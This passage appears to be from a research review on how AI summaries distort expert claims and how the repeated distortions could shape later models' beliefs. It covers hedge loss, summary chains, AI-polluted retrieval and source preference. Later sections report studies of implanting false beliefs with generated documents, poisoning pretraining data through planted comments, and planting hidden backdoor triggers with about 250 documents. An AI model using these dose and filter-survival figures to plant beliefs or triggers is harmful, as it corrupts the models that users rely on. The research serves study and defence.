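*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) is the most direct test of whether summaries lose disagreement. It uses conflicting claims about Vlad the Impaler's 1462 night attack on an Ottoman army, taken from the Romanian and Turkish editions of Wikipedia. A model summarised the claims under four different instructions, and a second instance of a model scored the results from 0 to 1.

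| Instruction | Neutrality | Disagreement preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Keep the conflict, and state which source makes which claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain instruction, the model tried to settle the dispute, often by choosing one side's version, for example on whether the attack had succeeded. The high score for writing as a historian is more surprising, because that instruction didn't mention disagreement. The perfect scores in the last row mean less, because that instruction described almost exactly what the judge scored. The test covered a single event and used an automated judge, so it can't establish a general rate, but it shows that a model can report both sides and may not do so unless the request encourages it.

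A model can also underrepresent minority views when it summarises many opinions at once. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, about tariffs and how AI changes life. Contributors were asked whether they held a minority view, and every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), citing research by Zhu and colleagues, reports that the order in which a model receives the opinions also affects its summary.

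Repetition is one likely reason that summaries leave out disagreement. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), many summarising systems rely on how often a view occurs, which favours the majority. If nine articles repeat Dr Osei's claim and one reports Lindqvist's objection, such a system may omit the objection, even if all nine articles rest on Osei's one study.

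These findings are limited because members of the public differ from experts. When nearly all specialists agree, a good summary should give a lone dissenter little space, so the EBU's toolkit treats both false balance and false consensus as faults. A fair summary of the sleep study would say that Lindqvist disputes the result and, if possible, how many other researchers share those doubts. None of these tests scored summaries against the actual balance of expert opinion.

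A summary can also include both sides' claims without attributing them. When asked why Ukraine can't join NATO, Perplexity mentioned that a country can't join during a war and that possible membership was a reason for Russia's invasion, but it didn't make clear that these claims came from opposing sides of the conflict. Copilot used an article about a Czech radio debate as a source but left out one side of the debate.

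Sometimes the disagreement is already missing from the source. Creanga and colleagues classified the citations in three language editions of Wikipedia's article on another battle, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330. In the Romanian edition, 91 per cent of citations supported the Romanian account, while the Hungarian edition was roughly balanced. Only 2 of the 119 sources appeared in more than one edition. An accurate summary of the Romanian article would also be one-sided.

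### Old views presented as current

Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems in the EBU study. Several assistants named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after his death. Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article for the claim that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford".

An expert's estimate can also go out of date. Soon after the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the United States Geological Survey's forecasting model gave a 35 per cent probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Perplexity later repeated the correct range as unconfirmed figures, but left out the date and the probability, and did not explain that the range was an early estimate rather than a count of the dead.

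The study has no separate rate for outdated statements, and its examples are mostly facts about events and office-holders. Researchers don't seem to have measured how often AI summaries present an expert's abandoned view as current. The present tense makes this mistake easy, because "Dr Osei says the compound helps" would read just as naturally ten years after she had changed her mind.

### Two kinds of error in a later model

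The table uses the invented sleep study to show what false beliefs about the subject and the experts each fault could give a later model.

| Fault in the summary | Possible false belief about the compound | Possible false belief about the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Drops Dr Osei's name | It is an established sleeping aid | None; the model learns nothing about her view |
| Quotes her as saying "It works" | It works, if the model trusts her | She is certain |
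| Credits her claim to Lindqvist | Little change | Lindqvist supports the claim |
| Says "experts agree" | The question is settled | Lindqvist has no objection |
| Presents a view she has abandoned as current | The old result still stands | She still believes it |

These are inferences, because none of the studies trained a model on the faulty text. How much naming a source affects what a model learns in training is a separate question.

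For little-known experts, a later model may more often lack information about who said what than get it wrong. The models in Berman and colleagues' study usually couldn't name the author of a quotation from memory, though every author had at least about 1,000 Google results. A later model might therefore learn Dr Osei's claim from summaries that all credit her properly, but retain only the claim and repeat it as plain fact.

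## Do the errors grow when summaries are made from summaries?

Errors usually grow when people or models make each summary from the previous one, and they often grow most in the first few steps. In some chains the text then stops changing much, but the errors already in it remain.

Researchers study this with a transmission chain. The first participant reads the original and writes a version of it, the second reads only that version and writes another, and so on. An AI summary of Dr Osei's study could be the last step of such a chain if the model summarized a news article based on a press release.

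### People summarising medical papers

In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West paid online workers to shorten 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each abstract had about 2,000 characters. One worker cut it to about 1,000, the next cut that version to 500, and later workers cut it to 250, 125 and then 64. The team ran eight such chains for each abstract.

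A 64-character summary loses detail even if its writer has read the original, so the team had other workers write summaries of the same five lengths directly from the abstracts. Any extra loss in the chains must come from summarizing earlier summaries.

The chains lost more information than the direct summaries, especially the most important information. At a given length, their summaries stated the paper's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often. They also lost much of the information about the outcomes that a study had measured, but less of the information about its participants. In the chains, 29 per cent of the facts that 64-character summaries fully preserved were about participants and 4 per cent were about conclusions. In the direct summaries, the figures were 14 and 13 per cent.

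One paper found that coffee drinkers were more likely to die during the study, but that the association reversed after the researchers adjusted for smoking and other factors. In one chain of summaries, this distinction became harder to follow as the summaries got shorter, and the last one contradicted the paper.

Workers who did well in a quiz on the topic lost fewer facts than low scorers when they summarised the abstract itself. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the chains, where even a knowledgeable worker can't restore a fact that an earlier worker has removed.

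A good intermediate summary sometimes helped. Workers who started from the best version at the previous step preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as those who started from the abstract, perhaps because the shorter text was easier to understand. They did worse on a few kinds, including the paper's conclusion.

### Chains of models

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed an invented news article about library renovations through a chain of 100 steps. At each step, they told a Gemini model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details.

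About nine details survived on average, and most losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, while percentages, quotations and hedges mostly disappeared. Half the hedges were gone after one step. Claims disappeared just as quickly, so some hedges may have been lost along with the claims they qualified. In those cases, the summary omits the claim rather than overstating it.

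Disagreement also faded in a second text, which described three views of how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 steps, an average of 0.9 of the three views remained, and only 59 per cent of the texts still included the point that every approach had drawbacks. People who read text from the ends of such chains found it more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

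The model could shorten these texts, so it could drop information. The library article shrank from 195 words to about 50, and the study had no direct summaries of the same length for comparison. Translation is a useful test because a translator is supposed to keep everything.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. They broke each result into small factual statements and had another model check these against the original. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After 100 round trips through Thai, the story had changed to one in which a small car received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a large rock.

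For both models tested, the average rate of factual loss on news articles was four to five times as high through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues think the models had probably seen less Thai in training.

The factual score fell further by the tenth round when each round passed through more languages. It was 0.054 out of 1 with French, Thai, Chinese and German, and 0.063 with only French and Thai. Both routes ended at 0.04, so nearly all the loss had happened in the first ten rounds.

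The temperature setting also affected accuracy in a smaller test through French. Near zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. All these models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so better translators may lose less accuracy than these did.

An earlier study, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), examined tone and style instead of facts. Six models rephrased, continued or took inspiration from 20 human-written texts for 50 steps, and the team measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each version was.

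Many of these properties drifted towards a stable value, which the researchers call an attractor. To find it, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = *a* + *s* × initial value.

If *s* is 1, a difference between two original texts survives in full, and if *s* is 0, the original has no effect on the final value. For any *s* between 0 and 1, repeating the process moves the value towards *a*/(1 − *s*), and the strength of this pull is 1 − *s*.

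Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero, while the length that texts drifted toward depended on the model. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, and GPT-4o mini made them longer. The pull toward these levels was weakest when models were told to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, and strongest when they were free to continue it. The study didn't test summaries, but they may drift more than rephrasings because they leave a model more freedom.

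### Why the direction of an error matters

The same kind of equation can describe the fate of an expert's "may". As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each rewriting removes a hedge with probability 0.2 and gives an unhedged claim a hedge with probability 0.1. If *u* is the probability that the claim is now unhedged, the probability after the next rewriting is

0.9*u* + 0.2(1 − *u*) = 0.2 + 0.7*u*.

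Dr Osei's claim starts with a hedge, so *u* starts at 0 and is ⅔ × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) after *n* rewritings. The table compares her claim with one that another expert stated without a hedge.

| Rewritings | Chance that Dr Osei's claim is unhedged | Chance that the other expert's claim is unhedged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 5 | 55% | 72% |
| 10 | 65% | 68% |
| Long run | 67% | 67% |

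After ten rewritings, a reader can tell almost nothing from the wording about which experts were cautious. If a model adds a hedge back, the hedge reflects the model's writing habits, because the model no longer has access to the evidence or the expert's own words.

The long-run share of unhedged claims depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. If a more careful model removed hedges with probability 0.02 and restored them with probability 0.01, two thirds of claims would still end up unhedged, but it would take much longer. After five rewritings, 9 per cent would be unhedged.

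In a long chain, the direction of the errors therefore matters more than the size of any single one. A model that removes and restores hedges with the same probability, 0.3, leaves at most half of the claims unhedged. A model that removes them with probability 0.05 and never restores any leaves more than half unhedged from the fourteenth rewriting onwards. In a chain of two or three steps, the second model is still the better choice.

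The probabilities vary in real chains, whereas this illustration keeps them fixed. When Belem and colleagues had sentences about X-rays paraphrased repeatedly, the sentences gained certainty more slowly than the claim does here.

Ghafouri and Ferrara observed the predicted convergence. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and sent each through 100 steps. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The tentative versions became more assertive and the most assertive ones became milder. Repetition therefore doesn't always turn caution into certainty, but information was still lost because a hesitant finding and a well-established one ended up sounding almost the same.

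### Searching a web that contains AI summaries

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a model can build on AI summaries, and on published answers based on those summaries, without new training.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated such a web for 1,000 questions. They collected ten pages per question through Google, then had a small model combine random selections of those pages into 20 new articles per question, written to rank well in search results. They added one article per question in each of 20 rounds. After each round, a ranking program picked the top ten pages and a model answered the question from them. They tried both a standard keyword ranker and a language model as the ranking program.

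| AI share of available pages | AI share of top ten, keyword ranker | AI share of top ten, model ranker | Correct answers, keyword ranker | Correct answers, model ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

AI articles took more than their proportional share of the top ten, although random selection would already have given them 67 per cent of the places in the last round. *Spiral of Silence* (2024) had already reported a similar trend, in which correct AI-written texts came to rank above correct human-written ones over time.

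The answers stayed accurate because the AI articles repeated correct information from the original pages. About 67 per cent of the AI articles contained the right answer, compared with 52 per cent of the originals. Repeating a correct answer doesn't add diversity, which depends on whether the writers found the answer independently.

Pages that aren't independent offer less protection against error. Suppose each page is right 70 per cent of the time and a model follows the majority of nine pages. If nine authors worked independently, the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time. If eight of them copied the ninth, it would be right only 70 per cent of the time, even though all nine pages would agree. Similarly, nine AI articles based on one summary that had dropped Dr Osei's "may" could all correctly report that she tested a sleeping compound, but none of them would reveal the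 omission.

Yu and colleagues also tested articles with deliberately false details. The model ranker kept almost all of these out of the top ten. With the keyword ranker, they filled 19 per cent of the places in the last round, but the answering model hardly ever cited them, and accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points. Those articles contained plainly wrong names and numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model ranker or the answering model would catch a missing hedge.

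The questions in that experiment had reference answers, so a narrower range of answers wasn't necessarily a fault. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) instead examined questions with many reasonable answers, such as which video games are the best of all time. Both work at Graphite, the marketing agency that counted AI-written articles. They had a model answer a question ten times from web pages, turned its answers into articles and gave the articles back to the model as sources.

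In 80 per cent of 1,528 simulations, the ten answers ended up essentially the same. In one set of 101 questions, replacing a single source with an article based on the model's own answer raised the share with matching answers from 3 to 23 per cent. Chance partly determined which answer was shared. The game *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first answers to the video-game question and in none of the last.

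The simulations added no new human-written pages. On the real web, such pages would probably slow the narrowing. In the most realistic version, where the AI articles competed with the original pages in a search, answers still converged for about three quarters of the questions or more. AI-written sources are already common, and Druck and Smith's detector flagged as AI-written 43 per cent of the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026. If answers about disputed expert claims narrow in the same way, a model might mention Lindqvist's objection in some early answers but no later ones.

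### What limits the growth

Some errors stop growing after the first pass, as changes in certainty mostly did in the scientific findings that Belem and colleagues tested. Wording also settles. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row. The models soon began alternating between two similar wordings, even when the team switched between models or prompts. A chain of 100 paraphrases may therefore do little more damage than a chain of ten, though the settled version can still be wrong. Facts are less stable than wording. When Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase news articles, facts were still disappearing after 100 rounds.

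Strict instructions slow the loss of information. Mohamed and colleagues found that a prompt forbidding the model to add, omit or change any detail preserved more facts than a simple request to translate. A low temperature also helped preserve facts, but not certainty. Instructions cannot restore information that an earlier summary left out.

Going back to the source can limit how much the errors grow. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with AI agents that played small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents played one after another, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. In the ordinary chain, each agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own game. In another version, each agent could also read the full record of every earlier game before writing a note of the same length.

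Liu compared both versions with a single agent that played all eight games and remembered everything. On the ten games where the ordinary chain had lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score the most, the average score was 1.65 out of 5 with ordinary notes, 3.47 with notes written from the full record and 4.24 for the single agent. Access to the record recovered 70 per cent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol, 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and only 40 per cent for a weaker model. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the old note or to list what was confirmed and what was still open made little difference.

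Those agents had to work out the rules over several games, whereas an expert's paper already states its findings, so the percentages may not apply to summaries of papers. Still, when one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained a false statement, the next note repeated it 60 per cent of the time and corrected it 16 per cent of the time, even though each agent, unlike a model summarising a summary, could check the statement against a game of its own.

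Models often summarise very long texts by summarising each section and then merging the summaries, which can amplify errors. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, also found that giving the model passages from the original at the merging stage improved the final summaries of novels and court documents on nearly every measure. The best method overall kept the intermediate summaries and added key sentences from the source.

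This remedy requires access to the original, which may be behind a paywall or, if the expert was speaking, may never have been recorded.

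## How does repeated text become a model's belief?

Suppose a corpus contains three primary documents stating that Dr Osei's compound "may" help people fall asleep, and 40 AI summaries that all omit the "may". A model that merely matched these frequencies, as pretraining encourages, would give the overstated version a probability of 40/43, or about 93 per cent.

The result is different if the summaries don't all make the same mistake. Suppose they make 20 different mistakes, with two summaries making each one. One pair says the compound cures insomnia, another says it works in children, and so on. Each wrong version has a probability of 2/43, or 4.7 per cent, and the correct version has the highest probability, at 3/43, or 7 per cent. A model that always gave its most probable answer would be right. A model that chose answers at random in proportion to their probabilities would still be wrong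 93 per cent of the time, but its answers would vary, and a user who asked twice might notice.

An error is therefore dangerous when many summaries share it. Four summaries with the same error outnumber three primary documents. AI summaries tend to err in the same direction, since most of the models Belem and colleagues tested raised the certainty of claims more often than they lowered it.

Errors that look scattered may also share a part. The 20 wrong versions might disagree about whom the compound helps but all use "helps". A model learning to predict the verb then trains on 40 documents with "helps" and three with "may".

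### Does training favour the correct version?

Real models might do better than match the frequencies of statements in their training data if correct statements were easier to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, while in another the wrong solutions applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type.

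Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P(wrong)).

The model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) favoured correct solutions when the errors were random, but not when they followed the consistent false rule. It scored 59.0 per cent with random errors and 48.8 per cent with the false rule, while a model that only matches frequencies scores 50 per cent. The second score is slightly below 50 because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, which makes them more probable.

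Researchers often compare the correct answer with only one wrong answer. By that measure, the same model rated the correct solution as more probable 87 per cent of the time, which greatly exaggerates its preference for correct solutions. The model couldn't predict which error would appear, so it divided the probability of a wrong solution among about a dozen possibilities, and each one received only a small share. The correct version of Dr Osei's claim is more probable than each of the 20 wrong versions for the same reason.

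Correct solutions also held up fairly well when random errors outnumbered them. With four random errors for each correct solution, the correct one had 36 per cent of the probability, compared with the 20 per cent it would have had if probability matched frequency. Models preferred consistent errors more often as those errors became more common. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs, rising to 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent of the solutions followed it.

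The difference between random and consistent errors also appeared in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference for correct solutions on the main set of problems. Krestnikov can't explain why models somewhat preferred correct solutions to one false rule of a different design. He had earlier argued that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress, but withdrew that explanation when control experiments failed to support it. He makes no claims about models in commercial use.

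For expert claims, the advantage may be even smaller than nine points. A correct solution follows from the problem, so a model can learn the method that produces it. A model has much less evidence about whether Dr Osei's finding needs a "may". Removing hedges also resembles a consistent false rule, because it changes many findings in the same way.

### Can generated documents create a belief?

To implant false beliefs, Slocum and colleagues started with 24 false claims and, for each one, wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A model then generated 40,000 documents per claim, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and revised them to support the claim more clearly. Working on one claim at a time, the team mixed its documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B further on the mixture.

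The claims ranged from plausible to absurd, and this made a large difference.

| Kind of claim | Example | How well the belief held up |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Well; a strict probe couldn't tell these claims from true ones |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Well; the strict probe missed three claims out of five |
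| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly well, but the strict probe identified the claims as false |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often poorly under scrutiny, and the strict probe identified the claims as false |

The trained models used most of the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. The claim about gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Telling a model that its training had included something false weakened its belief in the claim only slightly. In debates, models often defended the claims by citing supporting details from the generated documents.

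Longer reasoning made almost no difference either. The team implanted six of the claims in Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one answer, the model wrote that 350°F is the common advice for baking cakes, then gave the false figure of 450°F.

The strict probe searched for any consistent internal difference between 20 false and 20 true claims that the researchers had put into a smaller model. It failed on the newest events, which means the model represented those false claims much as it represented true ones. But training may explain only part of this, because the real events were surprising and the original model already treated the false versions as plausible.

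### How many documents did it take?

Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began to believe a false claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Obviously false claims needed more documents than plausible ones. On most tests, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims in how well the training worked.

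For plausible claims, training several times on a small set of documents worked about as well as training once on a large set. For one of the obvious errors, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones lowered the belief rate from 80 to 50 per cent. Developers who repeat their highest-rated pages, as the Olmo team did, may therefore strengthen a model's belief in a plausible error on one of those pages.

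Varying the documents affected how the model used a claim more than whether it repeated the claim. The team kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of prompts used to write them. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to make the model give the false answer when asked directly. More varied documents made it much more likely to apply the claim in related tasks. Ordinary summaries of one paper are probably closer to paraphrases, but developers who turn a page into a tutorial, a table and a list of questions may add that variety.

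The documents also instilled a belief more effectively when they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. How realistic they looked mattered much less. AI summaries that all say "the compound helps people sleep" are both direct and consistent.

Forty summaries of 500 tokens each would contain 20,000 tokens, a fiftieth of the low end of the 1 to 5 million range, so the experiment doesn't show that 40 summaries are enough. The threshold in pretraining could be higher, because the model in the experiment received the false documents in one burst, which probably made them more effective than the same documents spread through trillions of tokens. But it could also be lower for a claim about a new sleeping compound, which would have little to replace, whereas most of the experiment's claims had to replace something the model had already learned.

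### Do models learn less from weak sources?

Three papers might outweigh 40 anonymous summaries if models learned more from reliable sources. Slocum and colleagues tested for such an effect by rewriting their documents to name well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or nobody. Models believed the false claims equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

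Models can learn to favour a source under artificial conditions. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. The training data included questions and answers about each alias, and sentences saying whom it stood for. Each of those sentences began with one of two meaningless strings, which acted as the name of a source. One source's sentences always agreed with the questions and answers, and the other's never did.

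The team then trained the model on new sentences from both sources, this time without questions and answers to confirm them. The model later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when the sentence had come from the reliable source. The strings had no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage.

The effect was small. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger models, but it weakened when the sources were less consistently right or wrong. Real sources are rarely so consistent, which may be why the names made no difference in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. Or 40,000 documents that all agreed may have outweighed a small effect.

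Style is a more natural clue than a random string. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies, with different birthplaces, universities and employers. They wrote five texts for each biography, using one style for the first biography and another for the second, and trained a model on all of them. They then measured how often the model gave the version in one style the higher probability, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

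| Styles compared | Share of facts for which the model preferred the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

Because of the preference for formal text, the model might favour a polished AI summary over Dr Osei's own words if she first made her claim in a casual social media post. The preference would give neither her paper nor a newspaper-style summary an advantage over the other.

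Li and colleagues think models prefer formal text because it agrees more often with the rest of the data. They tested this by adding texts in a neutral style that supported one version or the other. When both versions had equal support, the preference for newspapers over novels disappeared. When the version in the novels had nine times as much support, the preference reversed. AI summaries could therefore gain credibility from agreeing with one another, even if they all repeat the same mistake.

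Models show much clearer preferences between sources when the sources appear in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, each with an invented source. In general, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. An academic title changed most models' preferences only slightly.

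Repetition reversed this ranking. When the prompt included the same table twice from one social media user and a conflicting table once from a government agency, all the models favoured the repeated table. When two users shared a single table, the models still favoured the government's table. The models therefore responded to repeated text rather than the number of people who supported the claim.

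These preferences concern text a model reads while answering, not text it learns from. A model that would prefer Dr Osei's paper to a blog when both are in its prompt may still have learned the blog's version in training.

### When true and false text compete

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues generated only documents that supported it, but on the web a distortion usually competes with correct text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied this competition in *Layer of Truth*. They took pretrained models, trained them further on texts about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of texts that gave a false answer.

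When 10 per cent of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. When 50 per cent were false, they gave it 27 to 33 per cent of the time. The rate rose above 55 per cent only when at least 90 per cent of the texts were false. Many of the remaining answers matched neither the true nor the false version, and their share stayed fairly stable, so false text mostly replaced correct answers with false ones and did not make the models less decisive.

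Models tended to keep their old answer through a long stretch of training and then switch suddenly. When all the texts were false, a shift became visible after about 100,000 tokens. So a developer who saw no change after adding a little false text couldn't assume that a little more would be harmless.

The false answers in that experiment were plainly wrong, but a study of Australian bushfires used milder errors, closer to those in AI summaries. During the 2019–20 fires, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom they had charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arrests for arson. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on text that included 100 short passages from such posts, 1.76 per cent of the total. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about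 the fires.

The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight.

Tian and Rizoiu then tested the wrong number and the wrong wording separately. Some passages gave the correct number, 24, but said police had arrested these people for arson. Seven of 12 answers from models trained on these passages repeated the claim about arrests, compared with eight of 12 when the number was wrong too. Models trained on passages that described the charges correctly never made the claim, whichever number the passages gave.

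The numbers are small, but the result is directly relevant to summaries of experts. The models learned the stronger wording from misleading passages that had the right figure but dropped the word "alleged". Similarly, a summary might report Dr Osei's 84 participants correctly but drop her "may".

In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu tested whether models would use a false claim as readily as they repeated it. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities. On direct questions, the models favoured the false capital 96 to 100 per cent of the time. The team then used the models' yes-or-no answers about groups of cities to choose a capital in a game. Training on the false statements raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 2 to 14 percentage points.

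Conversely, some models that still favoured the right capital on direct questions chose the false one more often in the game. In one experiment, the team trained a model on false statements in place of the true ones, then on the truth. The model then answered direct questions correctly but did no better than chance in the game. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, as they usually would on the web, the corrected model chose the right capital in 83 per cent of games. Correct text may therefore repair a model's answers without fully repairing the decisions based on them, though these tests of correction used few models.

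### How small a dose can matter?

A claim has to reach the training corpus before it can affect a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in comment sections would reach the corpus. They replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of pages, to avoid posting on real websites, and then ran the pages through Olmo 3's filters.

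About 3.4 per cent of crawled pages had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters. The chance of success for a page chosen at random is the product of these figures:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

The estimate is small, but so is Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data, at 0.067 per cent. The estimate also includes the many pages where nobody can comment. If someone has already pasted an AI summary into a comment section, only the last two steps remain, and the chance is about 4 per cent.

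Having a model rewrite the pages would remove only some of the planted claims. Graf and colleagues found that about two thirds of claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived rewriting, while strings of odd instructions mostly disappeared. An overstated finding is ordinary prose, so it would probably survive too.

The team also trained models from scratch on data containing small amounts of planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5 to 63.7 per cent when it made up 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, and to 71.5 per cent when it made up 0.1 per cent.

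Most of this effect disappeared when the team trained the model to follow instructions, as developers do before releasing a chatbot. The preference fell to about 54 per cent in every case, close to the 51.3 per cent of a model that had seen no planted text. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones. This is somewhat reassuring about weak preferences between companies, but a factual claim that fills a gap in the model's knowledge might last longer.

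*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) describes an experiment in which replacing 0.001 per cent of training tokens with medical misinformation made medical models significantly more likely to give harmful answers. The models still scored as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on clean data, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024), researchers finetuned four models on varying amounts of false medical advice. More false examples led to more bad advice in every model, including advice against Covid-19 vaccination.

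A small percentage can still be a lot of text. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 0.001 per cent was about 520,000 tokens. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, it would be 59 million tokens, or roughly 118,000 documents of 500 tokens each. Few expert claims could be summarised that many times, although a popular misconception might be.

### Why hidden triggers are different

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes a model behave in a particular way when it appears in a prompt. That number barely changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones trained on about 40 times as much text. The figure applies to hidden triggers and isn't a general threshold.

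An attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so nothing else in the corpus trains the model's response to it, however large the corpus is. A false claim about a familiar subject competes with correct text, and a larger corpus usually contains more correct text. A belief must also affect answers to many different questions without a trigger.

A claim about a new compound is partly like a trigger, because the compound's name may appear almost nowhere else. A model might therefore learn to associate the name with "helps people sleep" from relatively few documents. The trigger experiments didn't address whether the model would also use the claim in related tasks and defend it.

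The amounts in the table can't be put on a single scale, because the researchers measured different things.

| Study | Amount of false or planted text | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | Belief in one false claim | Belief usually emerged in this range |
| Churina and colleagues | Half of the further training text | Answers to factual questions | 27 to 33% false |
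| Tian and Rizoiu | 100 short passages | Claims in summaries and briefings | 15 of 36 answers mentioned arson arrests |
| Graf and colleagues | 0.001% of pretraining tokens | Preference between two companies | Rose by 11 points, then mostly faded |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | 250 documents | Response to a hidden trigger | The trigger worked at every model size |

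### Which expert claims are most at risk?

Inaccurate summaries probably affect a model's beliefs most when the expert claim is recent, rarely discussed and still plausible after distortion. A recent claim has had little time to attract accurate accounts, and a model has no older knowledge that contradicts it. If few people discuss the claim, a handful of summaries can outnumber the primary documents. Plausibility matters because Slocum and colleagues found that false claims were easiest to implant when the original model already assigned them a fairly high probability.

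Churina and colleagues found that models' beliefs about common facts shifted more than their beliefs about specialised ones, which seems to count against this. But their experiment gave every fact the same proportion of false text, whereas the proportion varies on the web. Millions of pages correctly name the capital of France, so a few thousand false ones would be a tiny share, but forty summaries could make up 93 per cent of everything written about Dr Osei's finding. A specialised claim may be harder to shift at a given proportion of false text and still be more exposed, because it takes so few false texts to reach a high proportion.

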